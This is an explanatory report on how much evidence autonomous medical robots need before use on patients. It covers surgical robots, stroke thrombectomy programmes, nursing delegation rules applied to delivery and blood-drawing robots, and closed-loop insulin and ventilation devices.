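Counting tasks instead of operations does not strengthen the evidence. The robot completed 136 tasks (8 × 17) without failure, which would put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 2.2% per task if the tasks were independent. But a robot that fails 2.2% of tasks would fail at least one task in about 31% of 17-task operations, which is the same limit that counting operations gives.

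For larger numbers, the upper limit on the failure rate after *n* operations without a failure is roughly 3 divided by *n* (the "rule of three").

| Operations in a row without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first row applies to the Toumai pig. Peregrin's figure for bile duct injuries is about 3 per 1,000 operations, or 0.3%. A robot would need about 1,000 operations without an injury (3 / 0.003) to show that it was no worse, or about 1,600 operations with one injury.

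A robot exactly as safe as today's surgeons would nearly always fail this test, with only a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 operations without an injury. Even a robot three times as safe would fail more often than not. A trial comparing robots directly with surgeons would be fairer but would need more patients. To have an 80% chance of showing that an equally safe robot does not double the injury rate, with the same 5% allowance for error, it would need about 4,100 patients in each group. The total of 8,200 is large for a research team, but American surgeons remove about that many gallbladders every four days.

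All these calculations hold only if future operations resemble the ones in the test. For SRT-H, the 31% limit applies to prepared pig organs held still by a third arm. It provides no figure for a patient with an inflamed gallbladder, and more successes on the same kind of organ would not change that. The results also depend on how failure is defined. The team counted whether the robot completed its tasks, but a patient would also care about a leak the following week.

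Someone might object to holding a machine to a standard that no trainee could meet. Hospitals don't require a young surgeon to perform 1,000 perfect gallbladder removals before operating without a senior colleague in the room. They rely on far fewer supervised cases, together with examinations and teachers' opinions.

One reply to this objection is that teachers know how trainees go wrong. A resident who can explain the anatomy and slows down when the view is poor will probably behave sensibly in a case that neither resident nor teacher has seen before. Nobody yet has comparable grounds for predicting how a network trained on 34 pig gallbladders will behave in an unfamiliar case. Software could also do harm on a larger scale. A surgeon with a bad habit harms that surgeon's own patients, but the same software could run on thousands of machines at once, and *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* puts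 the number of da Vinci robots in hospitals at more than 10,000. The objection has some force against demanding certainty before the first patient, but much less against demanding large numbers of cases before general use.

If a manufacturer retrains the network after 600 successful operations, those operations may not count as evidence for the new version. A small repair to one function may leave most of that evidence valid, but a model trained on new data could behave differently in rare cases that never came up in the first 600 operations.

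### The choice of comparator

A failure rate means little without a comparison to the alternative. The SRT-H team compared its robot with one expert surgeon. The robot moved its instruments more smoothly and over a shorter distance, but it was about 41% slower. Krieger told Science Friday that this was partly because the team ran it slowly enough to intervene. To let the surgeon and the robot work on the same organs, the researchers altered the instruments so that they made the motions of clipping and cutting without doing either. The comparison therefore measures movement and time, but not whether the robot's clips would have held as well as the surgeon's.

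Krieger called the comparison small and took it as an early sign that the robot was approaching an expert's skill. That is reasonable for smoothness, but moving more smoothly would not stop a surgeon from mistaking one duct for another.

*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* has a more informative design. In simulated operations, the same surgeon worked with a robotic assistant and with human assistants at three skill levels, the best of whom had long experience working with that surgeon. Using the same surgeon throughout makes it easier to attribute differences in the results to the assistant. Including several skill levels also shows roughly where the robot ranks among human assistants, which a comparison with a single expert could not show.

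A health system would naturally compare a robot with the average surgeon. If robots injured fewer bile ducts than surgeons do on average, replacing surgeons at random would reduce injuries, though nobody replaces surgeons at random. A patient whose own surgeon is much better than average could be worse off with the robot, even if the policy reduces injuries overall. For that patient, the robot should be compared with the surgeon who would otherwise operate.

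Comparing a robot with the best surgeon holds it to a standard that most surgeons do not meet. This could keep a useful robot from patients who would otherwise get mediocre care. The comparison makes more sense when a top surgeon is available and the hospital proposes to use the robot for another reason, such as cost.

Differences between patients can bias any of these comparisons. Suppose a hospital lets the robot operate only when the anatomy is clear and gives the difficult gallbladders to surgeons. The robot's patients would have had fewer injuries anyway. If surgeons injure the duct in 1 in 1,000 straightforward cases, the robot has to match that rate rather than the overall 3 in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3,000 operations without an injury. The discarded organs in the SRT-H training data make patient selection a practical concern.

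For supervised autonomy, the fairest comparison is probably between a surgeon using the robot and the same surgeon working without it. This includes both the injuries the surgeon prevents by taking over and any that occur because the surgeon takes over too late. Eight experiments in which nobody had to intervene cannot show how well an intervention would have gone.

### Strokes far from a specialist

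The comparison changes if no surgeon can reach the patient in time. In many strokes, a clot blocks an artery in the brain. A specialist can sometimes remove it by threading a thin tube through the blood vessels (thrombectomy), but brain tissue dies while the patient waits.

In August 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US agency that funds medical research, committed up to $175.3 million over five years to robots that could do this and other procedures without direct human input. Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026) reports that seven teams received contracts. Siemens Healthineers (2026) says it can receive up to $31.1 million for long-distance thrombectomy and will add $5.4 million of its own. MedTech Dive names the device maker Stryker as a partner in that project. Stanford University (2026)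 reports an award of up to $27.2 million for the M3bot, a microrobot designed to reach places that current catheters cannot.

The programme's case for autonomy rests on access. ARPA-H estimates that only 12% of the 335,000 Americans who could benefit from thrombectomy each year receive it. More than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that can perform it. The agency adds that every ten minutes of delay raises health costs by about $10,000. For a patient who would otherwise go untreated and be permanently disabled, a robot somewhat worse than a specialist could still be much better than no robot.

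This argument is serious, and the robot should not have to equal the best stroke centre in the country. But scarcity can also become an excuse for weak evidence. Many patients who live an hour from treatment could still have a late thrombectomy, or receive a clot-dissolving drug first, and the robot has to do better than that. Some of the 295,000 may also miss treatment for reasons unrelated to distance, such as relatives not recognising the stroke, and a robot would not help them.

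A small hospital with a suitable robot and a reliable connection could also have a specialist in another city steer the robot. Autonomy becomes necessary only if the connection is too slow or too few specialists are available. A trial comparing an autonomous robot with no treatment would not show whether autonomy was needed, because a remotely steered robot might have done as well or better.

Krieger gave Science Friday the usual promise that a surgeon would always supervise a robot like SRT-H and could take over. But a hospital without a stroke specialist has nobody to take over a thrombectomy if the robot tears an artery. Its patients, for whom the access argument is strongest, would therefore have the least protection when something goes wrong.

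A trial can need fewer patients where specialists are scarce, because the robot may offer a large benefit there, and large benefits are easier to detect than small differences in rare injuries. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of patients recover well with the care they can get now and that the robot would raise this to 45%. By the same method as the gallbladder calculation, a trial would need about 250 patients in total, compared with 8,200. Researchers could run such a trial in the places that lack specialists, so nobody would need to waive the requirement for trial evidence.

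A good result would still apply only to patients like those in the trial. If a city hospital with stroke specialists later bought the same robot to save money, the rural result would not show that the robot was good enough for its patients, who could otherwise be treated by those specialists.

The gallbladder researchers make a milder version of the access argument. Hansen and colleagues cite a forecast that the United States will be short of about 20,000 general surgeons by 2030. Krieger suggests that a tired surgeon could watch the robot do parts of an operation late in the day. This may well make the surgeon's day easier, but it doesn't free them for another patient, because someone still has to watch. A slower robot under constant supervision could reduce the number of operations. To relieve the shortage, the surgeon would have to leave the room or oversee several robots at once, and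 so far no experiment on soft tissue supports either.

### A staged route from the bench to patients

Nobody could begin with a trial of 8,200 patients, so the evidence has to build up in stages. Krieger said the Johns Hopkins plan is to test the robot on live pigs next and then, if it proves safe and effective, in a first study in people. ARPA-H expects its teams to show autonomous functions on the bench or in a biological model after 24 months, and whole procedures in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after 60 months. Neither ARPA-H milestone involves patients, so even a fully successful programme would end in about 2031 with human trials still to come.

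Researchers can use bench tests to try cases that would be too dangerous anywhere else. The abnormal organs that Hansen and colleagues discarded would be ideal for this. When a duct and artery cross, the robot may be right to stop and ask for help, so the score should give credit for stopping. If the score measured only completion, a robot that finished every operation, including those it should have abandoned, would get full marks despite being unfit for use.

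Tests on live animals add bleeding, breathing and healing, and let researchers check for leaks a few weeks later. The number of animals will always be small, and even 30 operations without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 10%. This stage works well for exposing common problems and for testing whether the surgeon can take over in time when the team deliberately creates an emergency.

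A useful intermediate step would be to run the software during ordinary operations without connecting it to the instruments. SRT-H makes this fairly easy because its high-level policy produces instructions in words, which researchers could record and compare with what the surgeon did. Thousands of such operations would expose the software to human anatomy at almost no risk to patients. But they would not show how it handles its own mistakes, because every image it received would result from the surgeon's actions.

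The first autonomous steps in patients should be ones that a surgeon can easily correct. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, suggests automating camera control and exposure of the operating area first, because this relieves the surgeon of routine work without displacing surgical judgement. Krieger expects the same order. He mentions a camera system that follows the operation by itself and has FDA permission, and he thinks robots could handle suction and hold tissue within a few years, well before they remove gallbladders.

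The evidence for each step can then match the harm it could do. If an autonomous camera loses the view in one operation out of ten, the surgeon is annoyed and has to take back control of it, so a few dozen cases may be enough to begin with. Holding tissue needs more evidence, because pulling too hard can tear the liver. For clipping, the robot could place an open clip and wait for the surgeon to confirm its position before closing it. Cutting should come last, when the team has a record of how often surgeons reject the robot's clip positions. If they were still rejecting one in fifty, it would be too early to let the robot cut.

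A robot's success at one step does not show that it can do the next. For example, a thousand good camera movements are no evidence that it can recognise the cystic duct. Each new function would need to be tested in its own cases, with legal permission for the trial and approval from an ethics committee.

A large comparison with surgeons would make sense only after these stages. It would need enough hospitals to include difficult gallbladders and surgeons who had no part in developing the robot. Hospitals would then have to keep recording injuries and faults, because an injury that happens three times in 1,000 operations will often not appear in the first hundred, and a fault that affects only an unusual anatomy found in one patient in 10,000 may not appear until the robot is in general use.

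## What nurses may hand over to a robot

American nurses have long had written rules for handing work to other people, and a hospital can test a robot against the same rules. The *National Guidelines for Nursing Delegation* apply to anything a state's own nursing law does not cover, and WTCS's *3.4 Delegation*, a textbook chapter, warns that those laws differ. The guidelines centre on a checklist from the mid-1990s called the five rights of delegation. Before delegating, the nurse needs the right task, the right circumstance, the right person, the right directions and communication, and the right supervision and evaluation.

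Even when all five are met, nurses may not delegate nursing judgement, and ANA and NCSBN extend this ban to any activity that requires clinical reasoning or critical decision making. A nurse can ask an assistant to take a temperature but not to work out what a fever means. Nurses also don't have to delegate. If delegating seems unwise with a particular patient, the nurse should do the work personally.

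### The five rights, tested on a robot

A task is right for delegation if it is covered by the delegatee's job description or the hospital's written policies, which should also state the task's limits. A robot has no job description, but its intended use serves much the same purpose and can be stricter. In August 2026 the FDA authorised the Aletta, a robot that draws blood, for adults in outpatient settings only. Drawing blood from a patient on a ward is therefore outside its intended use, even if the robot could do it well.

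The circumstance is right for delegation only if the patient is stable. If the patient's condition changes, the delegatee must tell the nurse, who then reconsiders the delegation. This is hard for a robot because it must first detect the change. An assistant who brings a patient water and finds him grey and sweating will fetch a nurse without having been asked to check on him, but a delivery robot without suitable sensors would not notice these signs.

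The right person has the skills and knowledge for the activity. The employer must test competence in that specific activity, keep the results and repeat the test periodically. A machine can meet this part of the standard, perhaps better than a person, since a manufacturer can measure thousands of attempts by near-identical devices. But delegatees should also turn down work they feel unable to do safely, and a robot can do so only in ways its engineers foresaw. If the Aletta finds no suitable vein, it does not try. If the patient mentioned fainting last time, it would still go ahead unless someone had built in a way to record that.

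Directions must be specific to the patient and must cover what information to collect and when to report it. The guidelines give the example of a patient who must not have blood drawn from the right arm. A human assistant can remember this and ask if the note is unclear. With the Aletta, the patient positions the arm, so the warning has to reach the patient, the supervisor or the software. The delegatee must also consult the nurse before changing anything or making "any decisions". Taken literally, this would stop a human assistant from choosing a vein, so it presumably means decisions beyond the ordinary performance of the task. The rule should be read the same way for a robot.

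The right supervision requires the nurse to monitor the activity, stay available to step in and check the outcome. The delegatee must hand the task back on request. A robot can do that if it has a stop button and stopping leaves the patient safe. This is easier to arrange for a robot trolley in a corridor than for a robot lifting a patient.

### A delegatee or a piece of equipment

The guidelines mention delegating only to nurses and "assistive personnel". On the plainest reading, a robot is therefore equipment, like an infusion pump. The nurse would have to know how to use it and check that it is working, but would not have to give it instructions or feedback.

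This reading is awkward because, if using a robot is not delegation, the ban on delegating judgement does not cover it. A hospital could install a machine that decided which patients needed a sedative without any nurse breaking the guidelines, even though a nurse who left the same decision to an untrained assistant would clearly break them.

Under the other reading, a robot is a delegatee once it does work that a nurse would otherwise hand to a person. The ban on delegating judgement and the nurse's right to refuse would then both apply. The nurse would also have to be satisfied that the robot was competent, but would have hardly any way to find out. Nurses learn how a colleague works by working beside them, whereas a robot's failure rates are in files held by the manufacturer and perhaps the hospital. Under the guidelines, the employer already shares this duty, because a nurse leader, ideally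 with a committee, decides which responsibilities nurses may delegate and to whom. For a robot, the employer would have to do nearly all the checking of competence.

The wording favours treating a robot as equipment, but the purpose of the rule on judgement favours the second reading, because a patient is no safer being assessed by an unsuitable machine than by an unsuitable person. Hospitals do not have to wait for new wording, because their policies may be stricter than state law. A hospital could classify a robot as equipment and still require staff to go through the five rights before using it.

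### Delivery robots and the hours they save

Song, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards*, made the largest claim about how much work robots could take over. They reviewed 199 publications and patents and found 26 nursing tasks that some robot could do or help with. They then took timings of the direct care that 7,073 patients received in 72 Chinese wards. Patients received an average of 2.32 hours of direct care a day, and the 26 tasks accounted for 1.44 of those hours, or 62%.

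The 62% time saving was calculated, not measured on a ward. The calculation uses timings from 2016 and assumes that a robot saves all the time a nurse spends on a task, even if the robot exists only as a prototype. Of the robots in the review, 72% were still designs, 13% were in testing and only 16% were in use. Nearly half of the 199 documents were Chinese patents, which describe an idea without showing that it works.

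Delivery is the most established use in hospitals. Moxi, a one-armed wheeled robot from the Texas company Diligent Robotics, carries supplies, medicines and laboratory samples. The Robot Report cites company figures of more than a million deliveries, each taking 20 to 26 minutes. The robot chooses its route and rides the lifts, but staff decide what it carries and to whom.

Most claims about the time Moxi saves come from its maker or its customers. In NCTV17's *Moxi robots at Edward Hospital save nurses over 100 million steps*, a nursing director in Illinois credits two Moxis with about 103,000 deliveries in almost three years. The robots had covered about 48,000 miles, or roughly 100 million steps at the usual 2,000 or so steps to a mile. The figure for steps saved therefore seems to be the robots' own mileage converted to steps, which assumes that a nurse would otherwise have walked all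 of it.

According to Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, Moxi got lost between floors at Good Samaritan, a hospital in Washington State, so nurses did not trust it with blood samples, which are useless if they reach the laboratory too late. Good Samaritan stopped using the robot in July 2024, and Tacoma General, in the same hospital group, did the same in August 2025. *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed* adds that nurses found the robots annoying and that managers could not justify the expense. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* reports that Serve Robotics, which now owns Diligent, expects $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital that runs Moxi.

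A second version, Moxi 2.0, is now reaching hospitals, including the one in Illinois. The company told The Robot Report that the first generation often had to move conservatively, and that the new one has the sensors and computing power to move more confidently. The Washington hospitals' complaints may be out of date, but there are still no independent results for the new model. *Evaluating nursing work systems and identifying barriers for robotic technology integration* (2026), an observational study of nurses' work, notes a general lack of practical evidence that robots will make a meaningful difference to nursing.

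Delivery could also come to involve more decisions. A plan by ChristianaCare, an American health system, would connect Moxi to patients' electronic records so that it could identify when nurses need equipment, supplies or medicines. The robot would still only carry things, but software would choose what to bring and when. A busy nurse might then assume that a patient was due a drug because the robot had brought it.

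### Nurabot and robots that lift

Nurabot is a two-armed robot on wheels from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn (Hon Hai). Its confirmed work is mostly delivery, though it is often publicized as a nursing robot. In UDN's *AI機器人護理師走入病房 掀醫療革命*, a Taiwanese news report from July 2026, a deputy director of nursing at Taichung Veterans General Hospital says the hospital first tried it on one ward, where it took wound-care kits and health-education material to the bedside. More hospitals have since begun to introduce it.

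Foxconn estimates that the robot saves nurses two to three hours a day and cuts their workload by up to 30%. NVIDIA, which supplies the computing technology, presents the 30% as a result the hospital obtained. Neither company explains how it measured workload, and a trial on a single ward would be weak evidence for the figure anyway.

The deputy director hopes that nursing robots will soon recognise individual people, speak to them in their own languages and help move them. Recognition matters most for safety because a robot that cannot tell patients apart cannot confirm that a medicine has reached the right one. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that the hospital and Foxconn plan personal care robots for a later phase of their collaboration.

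Nurses might benefit most from handing over lifting, because it injures them. Hospital nurses interviewed for *Inpatient Nurses’ Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* expected a robot's help with heavy patients to prevent back pain. Engineers have responded with more designs for this task than for any other, and 68 of the 199 documents Song and colleagues reviewed concern robots that help transfer patients.

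There is much less evidence from patients. In *Acceptability of Using a Robotic Nursing Assistant in Health Care Environments*, an older pilot study of a robot that helps people walk, one nursing student played the patient while another walked alongside holding an emergency stop switch. This can show whether students find the robot acceptable, but not how it performs when a patient collapses while walking. One of the newest commercial robots, which NEURA Robotics launched on 30 September 2026, moves only empty hospital beds. The company projects that each robot will free more than 1,300 staff hours a year.

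### Drawing blood

The Aletta, from the Dutch company Vitestro, goes much further than the delivery robots because it puts a needle into a patient without anyone approving the insertion point. A trained supervisor starts the session, and the patient or supervisor presses a button. The robot uses near-infrared light to find a starting point on the arm and ultrasound to look for a vein. It then uses Doppler ultrasound, which detects blood flow, to check that the vessel is not an artery. If it finds a suitable vein, it applies the tourniquet, inserts the needle, changes the tubes and puts on a bandage. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches and the draw stops.

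Luuk Giesen, Vitestro's chief medical officer, said in an interview about *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device* (Clinical Chemistry, 2026) that the device itself decides whether to puncture. On the 2017 scale it would probably be Level 4, above every surgical robot in the count of FDA-cleared devices. But its decisions are narrow. It chooses whether to attempt the draw and which vein to use, while a clinician has already chosen the tests and the supervisor loads the tubes.

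The main trial of the blood-drawing robot, designed by Giesen, took place in three Dutch outpatient departments in 2025 with industry funding from Vitestro. According to epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026), the robot succeeded at the first attempt in 94.5% of 1,633 patients. Published rates for trained American phlebotomists, who specialise in drawing blood, range from 93% to 97%. The trial had no comparison group whose blood was drawn by a person, so the comparison relies on other studies with different patients.

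The 94.5% also excludes the patients in whom the robot found no suitable vein, 110 of the 1,743 it screened. With them included, it obtained blood from 88.5% of patients. Among patients who described their veins as difficult, it succeeded in 92.7% of attempts, well above the 75% to 85% typical when people draw blood. But the hardest cases were probably among the 110, who still needed a phlebotomist. The FDA found the robot comparable to or better than phlebotomists only "when it proceeds with a stick", and the data behind that conclusion remain unpublished.

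Adverse events followed 0.6% of draws. All were mild, and most were faints or similar reactions. There were no serious injuries in 1,633 attempts, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 540 by the rule of three, so the trial is too small to show how often the robot causes rare harm such as nerve damage. A Chinese robot has a similar record. *Intelligent blood collection robot*, a 2025 review, reports success in 94.3% of punctures among 6,255 patients at a Shanghai hospital, all of whom had agreed to use it. The manufacturer's staff co-wrote the original study, *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2023).

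One phlebotomist may oversee up to three Alettas. Giesen compares the arrangement to self-checkout lanes, with the supervisor reassuring patients and helping with the machines. If 11.5% of patients need someone to draw their blood by hand, a rate based on the trial figures, the chance that at least one patient in a group of three will need it is 1 − 0.885³, or about 31%. Unless a colleague does those draws, the supervisor will often be drawing one patient's blood while robots are working on two others.

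### Dividing the work by caring

If hospitals assigned nursing tasks by success rate alone, robots would eventually get every task they do as well as people. Stokes and Palmer (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Nursing*, object to dividing nursing in this way. They imagine a hospital with no human nurses, where robots diagnose, wash and feed patients perfectly and even let them choose the robot's personality. They think most people would feel that something was missing, which they identify as caring, a relationship they believe current machines cannot enter into.

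Stokes and Palmer argue against an earlier proposal by Etzioni and Etzioni, who would accept robot caregivers as long as they were no worse than the human ones available. Stokes and Palmer reply that this would leave people only the tasks they still do better than robots. Etzioni and Etzioni gave reading emotion from tone of voice as an example of a human strength, but Stokes and Palmer expect machines to overtake people at that too.

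They instead sort nursing work by whether it is direct, meaning it involves contact with the patient, and whether it is fundamental, meaning it meets a basic need such as eating, washing, comfort or dignity. When care is both, a person should be present by default, even if a robot does the physical work. For example, a robot may lift the spoon, but somebody should be there to keep the patient company. When work is neither, such as fetching supplies, they see a positive reason to give it to a machine, because that leaves nurses more time with patients. Care that meets only one criterion should be judged case by case, with a stronger presumption in favour of a person when it is direct.

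This rule protects something that a trial would not measure, and it gives hospitals a usable default. It allows two exceptions, for patients who prefer a robot and for hospitals that are short of staff. The first is sensible, since some people would rather have a machine than a stranger wash them. The second could leave the rule with little effect, because a shortage of staff is the main reason hospitals give for wanting robots. A hospital that used this exception every night would make robot care without company its normal practice.

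The amount of caring a task involves is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Stokes and Palmer put preparing medicines alongside fetching supplies as work best suited to machines, since neither involves the patient directly. But preparing medicines is far more dangerous than fetching supplies, because a tenfold error in a dose can kill. A hospital would need a separate test for harm, such as the consequence axis of the FDA's grid.

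### What a nurse notices while turning a patient

Another objection to dividing nursing into tasks is that a single task often serves two purposes. A nurse who turns a patient in bed relieves the pressure on the skin, but also sees whether the heel is red, hears that the breathing is faster than it was that morning, and notices that a man who joked yesterday now won't answer. The instruction "turn the patient every two hours" doesn't include these observations, so they are lost when a robot takes over the turning, even if it follows the instruction in full.

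The problem is smaller, but still present, when nurses delegate to people. Assistants already wash and turn many patients, and they know less than nurses about what a change in a patient might mean. But ANA and NCSBN require them to report unusual incidents and any concern about the patient's condition. This works because people notice things they were not looking for. In the NEWS2 example, staff could act on the patient's confusion only because somebody had spoken to him and noticed it.

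A robot could observe some signs better than a nurse, provided somebody has thought to measure them. A sensor can count breaths all night, while a tired nurse may guess, and a camera could photograph the same patch of skin each time the patient is turned. This helps less with an unexpected sign, or with a patient who would tell a nurse about chest pain but sees no point in telling a lifting machine.

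A hospital could use the robot to turn the patient and have a nurse check the skin at scheduled times. If the robot turns a patient 12 times a day and a nurse examines the skin at three of those turns, the nurse avoids the back strain of all 12, and the patient gets three proper examinations, which may be better than 12 hurried glances. But the examinations take time, and a hospital that counted all 12 turns as time saved might leave nobody free to do them.

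The 62% estimate has the same weakness. Its largest item is ward rounds, at 0.53 hours per patient per day, and nurses make rounds to see how patients are. If nurses kept the rounds, the share of work robots could take would fall from 62% to 39% (0.91 of 2.32 hours). The next largest item is emotional and social support, much of which should also stay with people under Stokes and Palmer's rule.

### Three cases

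The table applies the five rights to a robot that fetches a drug, one that draws blood and one that decides whether to give a sedative that a doctor has prescribed "as needed". The third robot is hypothetical. The answers are the author's own, since the guidelines do not cover machines.

| Right | Fetching a drug | Drawing an outpatient's blood | Deciding on a sedative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Suitable, if hospital policy covers it | Suitable, within the intended use | Unsuitable, because the task is a judgement |
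| Circumstance | Suitable unless the drug is urgent | Usually suitable, as most outpatients are stable | Doubtful, because the patient's condition has changed |
| Person | Must find the ward and keep the drug secure | Good trial results where it finds a vein | No record of competence |
| Directions and communication | Drug, destination and deadline | Tests, tubes and any arm to avoid | Impossible to write in full beforehand |
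| Supervision and evaluation | Nurse checks the drug on arrival | Phlebotomist stays nearby and checks the tubes | Nurse would have to repeat the assessment |

A nurse can readily hand over fetching a drug, provided the nurse still checks the drug, the dose and the patient before giving it. The most likely failure is a late delivery, which nurses at Good Samaritan feared with their blood samples. A hospital can handle this by keeping urgent drugs off the robot. Giving the drug is a separate task, which WTCS's *1.8 Delegation and Supervision* lists among those that assistants may do only with advanced training and a written policy. A robot should not be given this task merely because it already carries the drug.

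Nurses may hand over blood drawing to a robot in an outpatient clinic, where someone trained is close by and most patients can walk in. On a ward, the robot would encounter patients who are confused, have a drip in one arm or cannot hold still, and neither its trial nor its authorisation covers them. The history of the task suggests that this limit could change. Dillard-Wright and Smith note in *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Nursing* that the law once barred nurses themselves from drawing blood. Evidence from hospital patients could justify extending the robot's use, but it would have to include the patients the robot was unable to treat.

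Delegating an as-needed sedative to a robot fails at the first step, which is deciding whether the patient needs it now. For example, a 78-year-old man may be pulling at his drip the night after a hip operation. His doctor has prescribed a sedative as needed for agitation, so the nurse has to decide whether to give it. He may be frightened, in pain, unable to empty his bladder or short of oxygen. If he is newly confused, NEWS2 calls for an urgent assessment. A sedative could quieten him in all these situations, but in some it would hide the problem or slow his breathing further. A robot that measured success by whether he became calm would therefore record a success even when the sedative had made him worse.

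Parts of the work could still go to machines. A robot could bring the drug, count the man's breaths and show the nurse when he had his last dose. The hospital could also write a protocol that allowed a dose only if his agitation score and oxygen level were both above set thresholds. The protocol would settle much of the choice in advance, as devices that adjust doses automatically already do, but someone would still have to score the agitation and look for its cause. If a camera did the scoring and the nurse got a message to give the dose, the hospital could classify the camera as equipment, and the nurse would still give the drug. But a nurse who gave it without going to see why the man was agitated would have left the judgement to the machine.

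## Devices that already adjust treatment by themselves

Some hospital protocols are precise enough for a machine to follow. If the rule is to give more oxygen whenever the blood oxygen level drops below a set figure, a machine can measure the level and turn up the flow. A closed-loop device measures a bodily signal and adjusts treatment in response, without waiting for a person. Such devices already control insulin, breathing and heart rhythm, so machines have been making some treatment decisions for years.

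### How the loop works

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) describes a sensor that measures the signal, a control algorithm that works out the treatment, and an actuator that delivers it. In automated insulin delivery, the sensor sits under the skin and measures glucose, and the actuator is an insulin pump. The algorithm compares each reading with a target that a person sets and calculates a dose, which the pump delivers. The patient's glucose then changes, and the sensor takes the next reading.

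The loop also needs safeguards. The device caps the dose whatever the rule calculates, and an alarm alerts someone when there is a problem. If a part fails, the device switches to a fallback mode, such as a fixed dose, until a person takes over.

A simplified insulin pump might have a glucose target of 120 mg/dL, a normal rate of 1 unit of insulin an hour and a maximum of 3. Every ten minutes, it forecasts the patient's glucose half an hour ahead by projecting the latest change forward. It adds 1 unit an hour to the normal rate for every 40 mg/dL the forecast is above the target, and subtracts at the same ratio when the forecast is below it. The numbers are illustrative, and the rule is much too simple for treating patients.

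| Time | Reading (mg/dL) | Change in ten minutes | Forecast | Rate from the rule (units/hour) | Rate delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 120 | 0 | 120 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12:30 | 160 | +20 | 220 | 3.5 | 3.0 (limit) |
| 13:30 | 180 | 0 | 180 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 14:30 | 140 | −10 | 110 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 15:00 | 110 | −15 | 65 | below zero | 0, with an alarm |
| 16:00 | No signal | – | – | – | 1.0 (fallback), with an alarm |

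At 12:30 lunch is raising the patient's glucose, and the limit keeps the pump at 3 units of insulin an hour. At 15:00 the glucose reading is normal, but the pump stops because the forecast is too low. At 16:00 the sensor signal is lost, so the pump returns to its normal rate and sounds an alert.

The safety of a fallback depends on when the fault happens. If the signal had disappeared at 15:10, returning to 1 unit an hour would have given insulin to a patient whose glucose was already falling. The pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, so a real control rule has to count the insulin that the body has not yet responded to. The FDA lists this among the limits manufacturers should consider. Without that limit, the pump in the table could keep adding insulin at 13:30 while the earlier dose was still taking effect.

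### Insulin for hospital patients

On a ward, a nurse usually checks glucose at intervals and adjusts the insulin within a doctor's orders. A closed-loop pump makes these adjustments automatically, but the doctor still decides whether the patient needs insulin and what glucose level to aim for.

The evidence from hospital patients is promising but limited. *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery* reports a pilot trial at one centre in 49 patients having planned surgery, all with diabetes other than type 1. Researchers randomly assigned 25 to a closed-loop system and 24 to a conventional insulin pump. The closed-loop patients spent 76.4% of the time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, compared with 61.2% in the other group, a difference of more than three and a half hours a day. The closed-loop group did not spend more time with low glucose, and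 nobody in either group had a severe low. However, a trial this small could easily miss a rare but dangerous overdose.

A 2025 meta-analysis, *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, combined ten trials with 786 participants who managed their diabetes at home and found that automated delivery increased time in range by 11.5 percentage points. In the trials that reported night and day separately, the gain was 19.7 points at night and 8.5 during the day. The gain is probably larger at night because there are no meals to raise blood glucose and nobody is awake to adjust the dose by hand.

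*Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in 26 adults on dialysis, who used a fully automated system and conventional insulin for 20 days each. Time in the target glucose range was 52.8% with the automated system and 37.7% with conventional insulin. One patient had severe low blood sugar during the automated period, but while the algorithm was not running. A hospital can't dismiss such an event as unrelated to the device, because patients will depend on it during interruptions too.

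### Ventilators and oxygen

In intensive care, doctors, nurses and, in some countries, respiratory therapists adjust a ventilator as the patient's condition changes. Closed-loop ventilators can make many of these adjustments automatically. The ventilator in the ACTiVE trial used the carbon dioxide level in the patient's exhaled air to set the size and rate of breaths. It used the blood oxygen level to set the oxygen concentration and, in many patients, the pressure that keeps the lungs open between breaths. It also continuously tested whether the patient could manage with less support.

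According to *ACTiVE*, The Bottom Line's review of the trial, clinicians chose targets to suit the illness and could override them at any time. A patient with a brain injury, for example, had a higher oxygen target than one with severely inflamed lungs. The ventilator took over frequent adjustments, but clinicians still decided when to remove the breathing tube.

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports a trial, large for this field, in which seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland randomised 1,514 adults. The analysis included 1,201 of them, and most of the others were left out because the researchers did not obtain written consent afterwards. Over 28 days, patients had a median of 16.7 days alive and off the ventilator with closed-loop control and 16.3 with conventional care, a difference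 that could easily be chance. Death rates were also similar, at 37.2% and 36.5%.

Closed-loop control kept patients out of dangerous ventilator settings more often, but only 13% of patients had enough data for that comparison. Severely low oxygen was also less common (16.0% versus 21.1%), though the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

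Earlier evidence looks more favourable to automation. NEJM Clinician summarises a meta-analysis of 62 trials with about 5,000 patients, in which automated weaning (reducing support until patients breathe for themselves) cut the average time on a ventilator by 1.7 days. The difference may partly be due to ACTiVE's comparison group, which, as The Bottom Line notes, received careful protocol-based care from clinicians interested in ventilation. Closed-loop ventilation may help more where staff are too busy to adjust a ventilator often, but ACTiVE did not test that.

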